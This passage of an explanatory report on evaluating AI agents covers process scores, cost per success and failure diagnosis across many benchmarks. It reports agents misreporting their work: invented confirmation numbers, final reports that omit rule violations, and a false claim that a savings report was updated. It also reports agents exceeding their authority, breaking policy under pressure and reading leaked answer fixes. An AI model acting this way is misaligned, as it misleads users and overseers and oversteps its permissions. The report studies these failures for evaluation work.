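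The 15 valid alternatives shouldn't count as luck. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in Sphinx, repaired it and tested the repair, but scored only 37 because its route had little in common with the graph. Without these runs, the Lucky share falls to 9.4%.

High-scoring runs can also waste many steps. The paper's tables list how often each of five kinds of waste occurred and how many steps it used up. Adding these up gives about 13.5 wasted steps in an average Ideal run and 7.4 in an average Lucky one. Ideal runs are often long and thorough, which gives the agent more chances to go in circles but also raises its coverage. A three-step run can't cover much of a route built from longer runs, even if the task needed only three steps.

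Some Lucky runs may be measurement errors. One task accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes, more than any other. It comes from Requests, a Python library for web communication. According to the paper, the agents in two of these runs, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex, never edited the library's source code. A patch that leaves the source unchanged shouldn't pass SWE-bench's tests, so either the program overlooked an edit or the grader gave a false pass. The label "incomplete implementation" is also uncertain, because it is based on low overlap with the graph, not on a review of the patch.

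Skipping verification may also matter less than one would expect. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on SWE-bench Verified in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Chen and colleagues then changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage writing tests. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant for any model. The experiment doesn't show that checking is useless, because agents can also check a repair with the project's own tests or a quick command. But a strong model that passes without writing tests may simply have understood the bug.

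### Loops in 4,000 runs

Evaluators can't build a reference graph for a task that agents rarely solve. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with Graphectory, a program that draws a graph of a single run. Each distinct action is a point, with an arrow to the action that came next. If the agent repeats an action, the arrow leads back to the existing point, so repetition appears as a loop. Other links show whether the agent is moving from a directory into a file or back out.

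The analysis covered 4,000 runs of SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with four models, on SWE-bench Verified. In one Django task, Devstral and DeepSeek-V3 produced almost the same repair in SWE-agent. Devstral took 15 steps. It changed the file in small pieces, repeated a failed edit twice, and finally ran a test it had written. DeepSeek-V3 took nine steps. It went into the wrong directory, came back out, made one edit and submitted it without running anything. Neither agent ran the project's existing tests. Devstral had better evidence that its repair worked, although DeepSeek-V3's run looks neater.

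Liu and colleagues also searched all the graphs for nine wasteful patterns, such as reopening the same file or making one failed edit after another. The patterns were common in successful runs, though less so than in failed ones. The most extreme example was a failed run in which Devstral repeated an editing command 183 times until it reached its spending limit.

Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four models, showed more of these patterns than the others, especially while searching for the bug. Its extra exploration probably helped on hard tasks and was wasted on easy ones. A graph of one run can't distinguish useful exploration from waste, because it shows that the agent returned to a file but not whether it needed to. The reference graphs in *AgentLens* help because the program doesn't count an action as waste if it belongs to a known successful route.

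The scaffold affects repetition as well. Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, report that merging repeated actions shrank the graphs by 14.7% on average. For Devstral, the reduction was 28.2% in SWE-agent but only 10.4% in OpenHands. The Lucky rates of the eight models, all measured in OpenHands, might therefore be quite different in another scaffold.

Liu and colleagues tested whether looping causes failure or whether agents just loop on tasks they can't solve. They monitored SWE-agent as it worked. When the monitor detected a loop, a skipped stage or a long stall, it sent the model a warning and sometimes also cancelled the last step. In 86 cases where the agent had repeatedly run into these problems, success rates rose by 6.9 points for Devstral, 13.0 for DeepSeek-V3 and 23.5 for DeepSeek-R1.

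The gains are less impressive than they sound, because DeepSeek-R1 went from only two successes in 17 cases to six, and the comparison favoured the monitor. A case without monitoring counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all its repeated problem runs. Monitoring reduced effort more clearly. Devstral's average run shrank from 99.5 steps to 39.6, so many of its loops had served no purpose.

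### Successes that broke rules

An agent can also work efficiently and still do something it shouldn't. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for this in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. They ran three models four times on each task and had GPT-5 judge every conversation. A run counted as a full success only if the agent passed the benchmark's own grader and six further checks. The agent had to follow company policy, describe that policy correctly, report data accurately, do what it claimed to have done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions.

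| Model | Retail, original grader | Retail, with checks | Airline, original grader | Airline, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successful runs failed at least one check, depending on the model and the type of task. On the retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 ranked ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking under the original grader but fell behind it when the checks were added. GPT-5 had the best record over repeated runs, but it passed everything in all four attempts on only 24% of the retail tasks.

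Cao and colleagues call these runs "corrupt successes", which is a harsh name for some of them, because one wrong sentence about the refund policy disqualifies a run just as an unauthorized refund does. Human reviewers checked all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 95% of the flags. They didn't check unflagged runs, and the judge, GPT-5, assessed its own conversations along with the others.

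Many of the violations are bad results as well as bad methods. If an agent invents a confirmation number or tells a customer the wrong refund amount, the customer is worse off even though the database is correct. A more thorough outcome grader could catch such cases without scoring the steps the agent took.

In other studies, most runs kept to the rules. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026), a small model did banking, travel and office tasks, some of which included planted instructions meant to mislead it. A program checked the model's actions against a written security policy, and most of the successful runs broke no rule. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software, the grader includes checks for forbidden actions and protected records. Agents passed those checks in 91.2% of the attempts at tasks that had them. The share of runs that break rules evidently depends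 on the rules and the judge as well as on the agent.

Pressure to finish can increase rule violations. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), the scaffold prompted 12 open models to continue whenever they stopped before completing a task, which led to more violations. Almost all of them came after the agent had seen the rule, and in most of the runs the researchers judged, the agent had written the rule down. The agent's final report often left the violation out, so a user who read only the report wouldn't know about it.

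*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight models four times each on 648 tasks that tempted them to exceed their authority. The agents usually had a permissible way to do the work, since at least one run succeeded without overstepping on 86% of the tasks. On average, though, only about a third of a task's runs succeeded that way. On 5.4% of the tasks, every successful run involved overstepping.

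### When does the path matter?

If a programmer wants one patch, has thorough tests and runs the agent in a disposable container, a Lucky Pass is as useful as an Ideal one. The second invoicing agent's ten failed edits left nothing behind, so there would be no point in marking it down. Scoring the path can also penalize a good new idea, as happened with the 15 valid alternatives. This is the main reason Anthropic advises grading what an agent produces.

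Wasted guesses matter more when tests are slow. If a project's tests take 20 minutes and an agent runs them after every guess, 11.4 wasted guesses take almost four hours.

The path matters even more when the agent can't undo its actions. The second invoicing agent could restore the folder it had deleted, but deleting records from a live customer database with no backup would be permanent. An agent that retries a refund without checking whether the first one went through may pay the customer twice. In such settings, checks for specific forbidden actions are more useful than a general score for orderly work, because an agent can explore, act and verify in the right order and still break a rule.

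Developers also reuse successful runs as training data, usually keeping every run that passes the tests. The new model then learns to imitate each step, including the useless ones. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that a correct final patch doesn't make up for bad reasoning or pointless loops earlier in the run.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, tested whether the quality of passing runs matters when they are used for training. They scored 155,144 passing runs on signs of good work, such as narrowing the search and trying something different after an error. They then trained copies of one coding model on sets of 1,024 high-scoring, low-scoring or random runs. The copies trained on high-scoring runs did best on SWE-bench Verified, although all three sets contained only passing runs. The high-scoring runs were also shorter, averaging 34 steps compared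 with 53 for the low-scoring ones, so brevity may explain part of the benefit. *ClawTrack* (2026) found a similar advantage at three model sizes with a different process score. Nobody has yet shown that selecting runs by the quality score in *AgentLens* has the same effect.

*RLVP* (2026) trained agents by trial and error on small tasks with rules that had no effect on the result, such as reading a record before changing it. Agents rewarded only for finishing learned to complete the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every attempt. Adding a penalty for violations taught them to follow the rules without making them passive.

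A passing run can be a poor training example because the agent found a leaked answer, and a failed run may still contain a good diagnosis of the problem. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) therefore selects training runs by how the agent worked rather than whether it passed.

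## How much effort and money does a success take?

The two invoicing agents got the same score, but one took about five times as many steps as the other, and somebody pays for every step. Evaluators measure effort in steps (calls to the model), in tokens, which include the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, and in time. Cost per run converts the tokens into money at the provider's prices. To take failures into account, one divides by the success rate:

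cost per success = average cost per run / success rate

If a run costs $2 and half of the runs succeed, each success costs $4, because the user also pays for the failures.

### The bill in TheAgentCompany's 2025 results

The steps and costs that Xu and colleagues published make this calculation possible for these five models, all in the OpenHands scaffold:

| Model | Success rate | Steps per task | Cost per task | Cost per success |
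|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 27.2 | $4.20 | $13.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.3% | 27.8 | $4.10 | $15.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 39.9 | $0.60 | $5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 14.6 | $1.30 | $15.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 20.9 | $0.90 | $13.0 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had by far the lowest cost per success, but only because its tokens were cheap. It took about 350 steps per success, compared with 90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Xu and colleagues found that it got stuck in loops or explored the environment aimlessly. GPT-4o took the fewest steps per task, apparently because it was better at giving up early on tasks it couldn't do. A low step count can therefore mean that an agent works efficiently or that it gives up early.

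### When the cheaper agent costs more

The $5.3 figure leaves out the cost of checking whether each run succeeded. Gemini 2.0 Flash produces almost eight failures for every success, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produces about two. If checking each result costs c dollars, the cost per success becomes (cost per run + c) / success rate, and the two models cost the same when c is about $1.60. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, value people's time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. At that rate, $1.60 pays for just under three minutes. If a person needs longer than that to check a spreadsheet or a report, Gemini 2.5 Pro costs less per success.

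Dividing by the success rate also assumes that a user can get a success by trying again. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the measure for each problem separately, as the cost of an attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. If the model can never solve the problem, the cost is infinite. An average over a whole benchmark hides such problems. If the two imaginary agents that both score 70% cost $1 per run, each has a cost per success of $1.43. Agent B can solve any of the ten tasks for $1.43 on average, but agent A solves seven for $1 each and can never solve the other three.

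Erol and colleagues avoid infinite costs by making a human expert available for every problem. The same idea helps choose between the two Gemini models. Suppose an employee does every task the agent fails, at $50 per task. The average task then costs $4.20 + 0.697 × $50 = $39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.60 + 0.886 × $50 = $45 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro is cheaper overall whenever the employee's work costs more than about $19 per task, which is 34 minutes at the average wage. Many of TheAgentCompany's tasks take people longer than that.

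### Score and cost on one chart

Much of the case for comparing agents on cost as well as score comes from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024). They argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that a score alone can't identify a better design, because anyone with a way to check answers can raise the score by paying for more attempts. They compared three published coding agents with deliberately simple methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One of the simple methods, "warming", calls the model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until its code passes the example tests.

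None of the three published agents was significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. The papers on these agents credited their results to ideas such as reflection and debugging, but did not compare the agents with simple retries. HumanEval is much easier than SWE-bench, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that such ideas may help more on harder tasks.

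Kapoor and colleagues recommend plotting each agent's accuracy against its cost. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other option is both cheaper and more accurate. In the TheAgentCompany table, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B are off the frontier because Gemini 2.0 Flash costs less and completes more tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet costs ten cents less per task than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is off the frontier too, because Kapoor and colleagues count mixtures of agents as options. Sending a random 97% of tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the rest to Gemini 2.0 Flash would cost $4.10 per task, the same as Claude, and would complete about 29.8% of tasks, compared with Claude's 26.3%.

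*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026), by much of the same team, applied this method on a larger scale. It ran nine models on nine benchmarks, and the 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven benchmarks, and the most expensive model for only one. Often a small gain in accuracy cost a great deal. On ScienceAgentBench, for example, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

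On Online Mind2Web, running the whole benchmark cost $171 with GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use. Their accuracy differed by only two points. The paper gives this as an example of how much scaffolds matter, but the models also differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the scaffold caused the whole ninefold gap in cost.

### Does more reasoning buy more successes?

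The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared lower and higher reasoning-effort settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Accuracy was equal or lower at the higher setting in 21 of them. The abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. The higher setting for the Claude models was also modest, at 4,096 tokens. The result is good evidence that this amount of extra reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy in 2025, but weak evidence that it reduced accuracy.

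In October 2026, Sun and colleagues reported that eight newer models often, but not always, solved more tasks at higher effort. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at the "high" setting and 73 at "xhigh". At "xhigh" it solved five tasks it had failed at "high", but failed eight it had solved. Each task had only one run per setting, so chance could explain these changes.

More reasoning effort can raise the cost of a success. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, and the number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. The model evidently doesn't stop sooner when a task is easy. Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost. On a set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, running without reasoning took 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than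 four times as much.

Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from leaked answers. In the original SWE-bench Pro environment, GPT-5.6 Sol read the human-written fix in the version history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

One suggested method is to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if a check shows that the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest effort. All eight models tested solved more tasks this way, but four of them cost more. The comparison favours the method because it allows a second attempt at every failed task, while always using the highest effort allows only one attempt per task.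 The method also needs a reliable check, which many users don't have.

The user's waiting time can cost more than the model. When Sun and colleagues priced that time at the average wage, it made up over 80% of the total cost of GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench at every setting they compared. The average wage is a reasonable price if the user sits and waits, but too high if they do something else in the meantime.

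### Failures cost more than successes

An agent that succeeds can stop, whereas one that is stuck may continue until it reaches a limit. Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Effi*, call the result "expensive failures". They ran five scaffolds with three small models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and recorded the average tokens in failed and successful runs:

| Scaffold | Model | Tokens per failed run | Tokens per successful run |
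|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o mini | 8,867,000 | 1,865,000 |
| OpenHands | Llama 3.3 70B | 1,068,000 | 238,000 |
| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4o mini | 328,000 | 25,000 |
| Agentless | GPT-4o mini | 58,000 | 54,000 |

SWE-agent with GPT-4o mini solved 10% of the tasks. Counting failed runs, each success took about 82 million tokens, 98% of which went into the failures. The scaffold's limit was $1 per task, so a cheap model could run for longer than an expensive one. Agentless largely avoids these long failures because it follows a fixed sequence of stages.

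Long runs are expensive because the scaffold usually sends the whole record back to the model at every step. If the first prompt has s tokens and each step adds d more, the total input over n steps is

n × s + d × n(n − 1) / 2

If a prompt starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each step, the model processes 480,000 input tokens over a 20-step run and 1.76 million over a 40-step run, almost four times as many. Blind retries therefore cost more late in a run, when the model has to reread everything before them.

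Hard tasks both take longer and fail more often, so these averages don't prove that the extra tokens were wasted. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for task difficulty by running eight models four times on each SWE-bench Verified task and comparing runs of the same task. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The most expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, also ranked runs within each task by token use. The fifth that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most.

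Some models use far fewer tokens than others on tasks they fail to solve. Bai and colleagues compared the 230 tasks that all eight models solved with the 100 that none solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the unsolved tasks than on the solved ones, while Kimi K2 used about two million more. A success rate doesn't measure whether a model stops early when it is failing, although stopping early would save a good deal of money for a company with many impossible requests.

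Budgeting is difficult, partly because token use varies so much between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their token use after inspecting the repository but before attempting the repair. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. Experts' difficulty ratings also predicted token use only modestly. About 7% of the tasks that they expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

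Fan and colleagues propose a score that accounts for the token budget. They plot the share of tasks solved against the tokens allowed per task, up to two million, and take the average height of the curve. AutoCodeRover with Qwen3-32B solves 38.0% of tasks and scores 37.1%, because its successes come early. SWE-agent with GPT-4o mini solves 10.0% but scores only 5.1%. The curve depends only on when successes occur, so a failed run lowers the score equally whether it stops after ten thousand tokens or two million. The score therefore doesn't reflect the expensive failures the paper describes.

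### Costs in late 2026

Some benchmarks now publish cost next to the score. On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard run by the evaluation company Vals AI, scoring 97.0% with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. An average run cost $1.29, used 1.09 million tokens and took 9 minutes and 37 seconds. Because so few runs failed, the cost per success was only slightly higher, at $1.33. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than a point behind, so a buyer choosing among the three would have more reason to compare cost and speed than scores.

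If maintainers rejected half of the passing patches, as METR estimated they would for older models, each acceptable patch would cost about $2.70, and maintainers would also spend time reviewing the rejected ones.

Cognition plots FrontierCode 2.0 scores against the average cost per run. Claude Opus 5.5 is at the expensive end of the frontier, and GPT-6.1 Sol does particularly well for its price. Readers can't work out a cost per success from this chart, because the score isn't the share of tasks solved.

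### Which figures survive a price change?

Dollar costs go out of date quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, according to the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The same cut to Gemini 2.5 Pro would lower its cost per success on TheAgentCompany from $13.9 to $2.8, below Flash's $5.3, even if both agents did exactly the same work as before.

Caching causes a similar problem. Once a provider has processed a stretch of text, it can reuse that work and charge much less when the scaffold sends the text again. Xu and colleagues assumed no caching, so their figures may be higher than a user's actual bill. Bai and colleagues found that even with this discount, cached text was the largest part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost, because the agent reread so much of it.

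*AI Agents That Matter* recommends publishing an agent's dollar cost, because a company choosing an agent needs to know today's price and a substitute such as the model's size can mislead it. The paper accepts that falling prices make dollars a poor measure for researchers comparing models over time, so it also recommends publishing input and output token counts, which let anyone recalculate the cost later. Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard lets readers do this by entering new token prices.

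Providers charge different rates for new input, cached input and output tokens, so readers can recalculate a run's cost accurately only if the evaluator reports each count separately. Token use also depends on the scaffold. In *SWE-Marathon*, the median run with GPT-5.5 used 0.4 million tokens in Terminus-2 and 4.8 million in Codex. Running times are harder to reuse than token counts because they depend on the provider's servers and on how many runs the evaluator starts at once.

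Token counts can't fully replace prices, because one model's tokens may cost many times as much as another's. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when usage was measured in tokens, but for only one when it was measured in dollars.

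## How do agents fail, and why does a failure rate not say?

A failure rate counts every failed run equally, though different failures can need quite different fixes. An agent may stop too early, repeat the same steps, misread a page, report a success that didn't happen, or damage something.

Xu and colleagues describe two contrasting failures in TheAgentCompany, the simulated office. In one, the agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom on the team to introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi from the frontend team, but the agent treated the task as finished without contacting her. In the other, the agent couldn't find the person it needed to question on RocketChat, the company's messaging service, so it gave another user that person's name.

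The first agent did no damage, and an employee could pick up the task by sending Chen Xinyi a message. The second left a false name in the messaging system, where other people might rely on it. A grader that checked only the recipient's name might have passed it. Xu and colleagues give these cases as examples and don't count how often each kind occurred. Counting them requires knowing what each action meant, which is hard to reconstruct from clicks and keystrokes.

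### Finding the right item and acting on it

WebStep, a benchmark introduced in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* in June 2026, creates such a record automatically. It has 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted websites, each built around a model of the site's contents and rules. When the agent clicks, this model works out the new state and redraws the page. The state includes where the agent is on the site, such as its search terms and filters, and every fact the site has shown it about an item, such as a price or a seller. The log therefore records a series of clicks and keystrokes as "searched" or "opened this product", without anyone having to interpret them afterwards.

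In one kind of task, the agent has to add a bag to the cart, and only one bag in the shop meets all the conditions. Many tasks include decoys that look the same as the right item in the search results and differ from it only on their own pages. Researchers can then use the log to measure how well an agent finds the item separately from how well it completes the task. An agent has found the item if the right one is the last it opens before first attempting the final action. Its completion rate is the share of those runs in which it then succeeds.

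| Agent | Success rate | Found the item | Completed the task after finding it | Interface actions per task | Share of failures that came after finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 | 18% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 | 14% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 22.1 | 21% |
| OpenAI CUA (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 19.7 | 39% |
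| Claude CUA (Sonnet 4.6) | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 14.3 | 39% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For example, UI-TARS found the item but then failed on 12.8% of tasks (49.2% × (1 − 0.739)), which is about a fifth of its failures.

The three small agents had almost the same success rate. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl but was less likely to finish the job. Fara took about half as many actions as UI-TARS and saw the least of the information it needed. These differences are modest, since all three failed mostly because they didn't find the item. By contrast, in almost two-fifths of the two strongest agents' failures, the agent had found the right item but then did the wrong thing with it or did nothing.

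In one task, the agent must find a message from Finley Clark and react with a fire emoji. Fara never found the message. GUI-Owl opened the right conversation but added the wrong emoji. Better searching would help Fara but not GUI-Owl, and Finley Clark would also see GUI-Owl's mistake.

WebStep also compares failed and successful runs of the same task to find the last state they shared. Sometimes the failed run then took a wrong turn, most often by opening the wrong item's page. Sometimes it acted while the successful run was still gathering information, or kept browsing when the successful run acted. After missing the right moment to act, OpenAI CUA spent 64% of its extra actions opening more items, whereas GUI-Owl and Fara spent 48% of theirs moving between pages. Where the runs diverge doesn't prove what caused the failure, because an agent can take a different route that still works and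 make the mistake that causes the failure later.

An overall score for one website can also hide opposite weaknesses. On the question-and-answer site, Claude CUA used the necessary navigation actions 30 points more often than OpenAI CUA, but opened the necessary detail pages 6.7 points less often. An action counts as necessary if it appears in one shortest solution, so an agent that took another valid route would look worse than it is. An agent also gets credit for using a kind of action even if it did so badly.

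More decoys widened the gaps between agents. With three decoys instead of one, the two strongest agents lost about 10% of their success at finding the item, while the others lost between 26% and 49%. The results, like those from other self-hosted sites, may not carry over to the live web.

### Failed repairs that resemble good ones

Coding agents work in repositories that have no such built-in log. For SWE-bench Verified, *AgentLens* instead compares failed runs with graphs built from successful ones. Of 679 failed runs, the paper labels 54.9% "Partial-fail", meaning they scored at least 40 out of 100 for the quality of their work, and the other 45.1% "Off-track". In failed runs, agents were also 58% more likely than in passing runs to visit files that no known solution needed.

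A Lucky Pass scores less than 37 without the ten points for passing, so every Partial-fail run scored higher for its work than any Lucky Pass. Ranking these runs by outcome alone puts the less orderly ones first.

The paper suggests that roughly half of the failures are recoverable because the agent followed a reasonable strategy and made a local mistake. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by letting the agents resume with a hint. An agent can also read the right files in the right order and completely misunderstand the bug. Its run could then score highly for resembling a successful one, even if its patch was far from correct.

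### Who decides why a run failed?

Naming the cause of a failure usually takes human judgment. Researchers read trajectories, note the problems and group them into categories. Several people then label the same runs independently, and the team rewrites the definitions that caused disagreement.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used this method on systems in which several agents divide up a task. Their classification, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The shares come from the paper's October 2025 version:

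| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Unclear roles, no rule for when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Lost information, conflicting assumptions |
| Verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, accepting a wrong result |

These shares describe seven multi-agent frameworks of that time and may not hold for other designs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams in which each agent has private information. Three of MAST's 14 kinds of failure, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, don't arise in those teams because they can only happen when agents share a process.

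Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

MAST's annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, but only after three rounds of refining the definitions. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. With two equally common labels, people guessing at random would agree half the time, so annotators would have to agree on 94% of runs to reach (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88. A language model that applied the finished definitions reached 0.77. The human figure shows that trained people can use MAST consistently, but it doesn't show that newcomers would read a failed run the same way.

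Agreement before discussion can be much lower. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators first judged failed multi-agent runs independently, and their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.72 for which agent was responsible and 0.64 for which step. Some categories are also harder to agree on than others. Annotators can more easily agree that a report contradicts the code than that the agent should have changed its plan. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), annotators reached a kappa of 0.85 after five rounds, but the paper treats its findings about agents' depth of thought and adaptability as less certain.

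A language model can save people much of the reading. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for coding runs, including 1,184 failures, and two people checked the evidence and settled every label. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, though working from the same drafts may have raised it.

Annotators also need a rule for deciding which of several mistakes in a run caused it to fail. *AgentRx* (2026) picks the earliest mistake from which the agent never recovers. The second invoicing agent's ten bad edits wouldn't count under this rule, because its eleventh edit worked.

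### Can a model find the mistake?

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) records 841 errors in reasoning, planning or system execution across 148 trajectories from GAIA and SWE-bench Lite. Each error has a location, a category and an impact of low, medium or high. Human labelling and checking took almost two hours per trajectory. Bad formatting and ignored instructions make up 42% of the errors, but that figure is a poor guide to ordinary coding runs because the researchers added restrictions to the SWE-bench prompts to provoke mistakes.

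Deshpande and colleagues then gave eight models the trajectories and asked them to find the errors. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a joint accuracy in locating and categorizing errors of 18.3% on GAIA and 5.0% on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench trajectories were too long for three of the models to process.

Newer models didn't solve the problem by themselves. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, May 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 scored only 14.6% and 1.4% when it read each trajectory in one go, but 61.6% and 63.8% when it judged each step separately, with some further checks on the whole run. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools. They define joint accuracy as the share of *reported* errors that match an annotation, so a judge could score well by reporting few errors and missing many.

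Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, avoid that weakness by measuring the share of annotated errors that the judge finds. Their method, which checks each claim against its source in the trajectory, outperformed TRAIL's own judge in October 2026. Their results can't be compared directly with the Deepchecks figures because the definitions differ.

Finding the decisive step is still unreliable on unfamiliar agents. *RecordRoute* (2026) trained a model to find it and tested the model in November on benchmarks absent from its training data, where it picked the exact step 79% of the time on average. On unfamiliar agent frameworks, the average fell to 55%. When all the runs from those frameworks were pooled, the model scored 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always blaming the last step.

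A rough location of the critical error can be enough for a developer reading the trajectory. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) came within five steps of it in 72.8% of cases. But a monitor meant to interrupt the agent can't use a late warning. When only guesses at the right step or up to three steps before it counted as correct, accuracy was 50.2%.

### A harmless stop and a wrong payment

Suppose a company gives each of two agents 1,000 invoices to pay. The cautious agent fails on 100 of them, and each time it stops and leaves the invoice for an employee, which costs $10. The bold agent fails on only 50. It stops on 40 of those and sends the other ten payments, of $3,000 each, to the wrong supplier. If p is the probability of each kind of failure and c its cost, then

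expected loss per task = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

The bold agent fails half as often as the cautious agent, but its failures cost $30.40 per invoice, compared with $1 for the cautious agent. The bold agent would be the better choice only if a wrong payment cost less than $60 on average, for instance because the bank could easily reverse it.

Severe failures can be common even in a careful agent. ToolEmu, a 2023 test, used a language model to imitate bank accounts, health records and smart locks in 144 risky situations. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), the safest agent made potentially severe mistakes in 23.9% of cases, often because it assumed something instead of asking. Human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures the automatic evaluator found, so the true figure may be lower. The agents tested are also several generations old.

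The harm can grow if nobody notices the failure. Sanayei and colleagues describe an agent that had to track a user's February spending and update a savings report. It replied that it had updated the report, which listed Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data it had retrieved showed $1,832.48. Someone who trusted the reply would plan with $685 that they had already spent. If the agent had stopped with an error message, the user would at least have known to check.

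Judges that rely on the agent's own account miss many such failures. Sanayei and colleagues compared how well different judges identified unmet requirements in 100 personal-assistant runs. They measured this with F1, which reaches 1 only when a judge finds every unmet requirement and raises no false alarms. A judge given only the agent's reply scored 0.65, while their own method, which also inspected the files and the trajectory, scored 0.96.

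People may agree more easily on what harm an agent caused than on how it failed. For *ATBench* (2026), three annotators each labelled 50 unsafe runs. They matched the final label for the kind of harm 80% to 88% of the time, but the label for how the agent failed only 60% to 72% of the time. A benchmark could report what its failed runs damaged even where experts disagree about why they failed. Rating how serious the damage is would be harder because it depends on the user, such as whether they have a backup of a deleted folder.

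### Which failures have newer models shed?

In July 2026, Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on 19 benchmarks and sorted the problems into six groups: using tools, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and faulty measurement, such as scores inflated by leaked solutions or weak tests. They found the clearest progress on short, well-specified work, such as choosing the right function for a single request, simple web tasks and narrow coding jobs.

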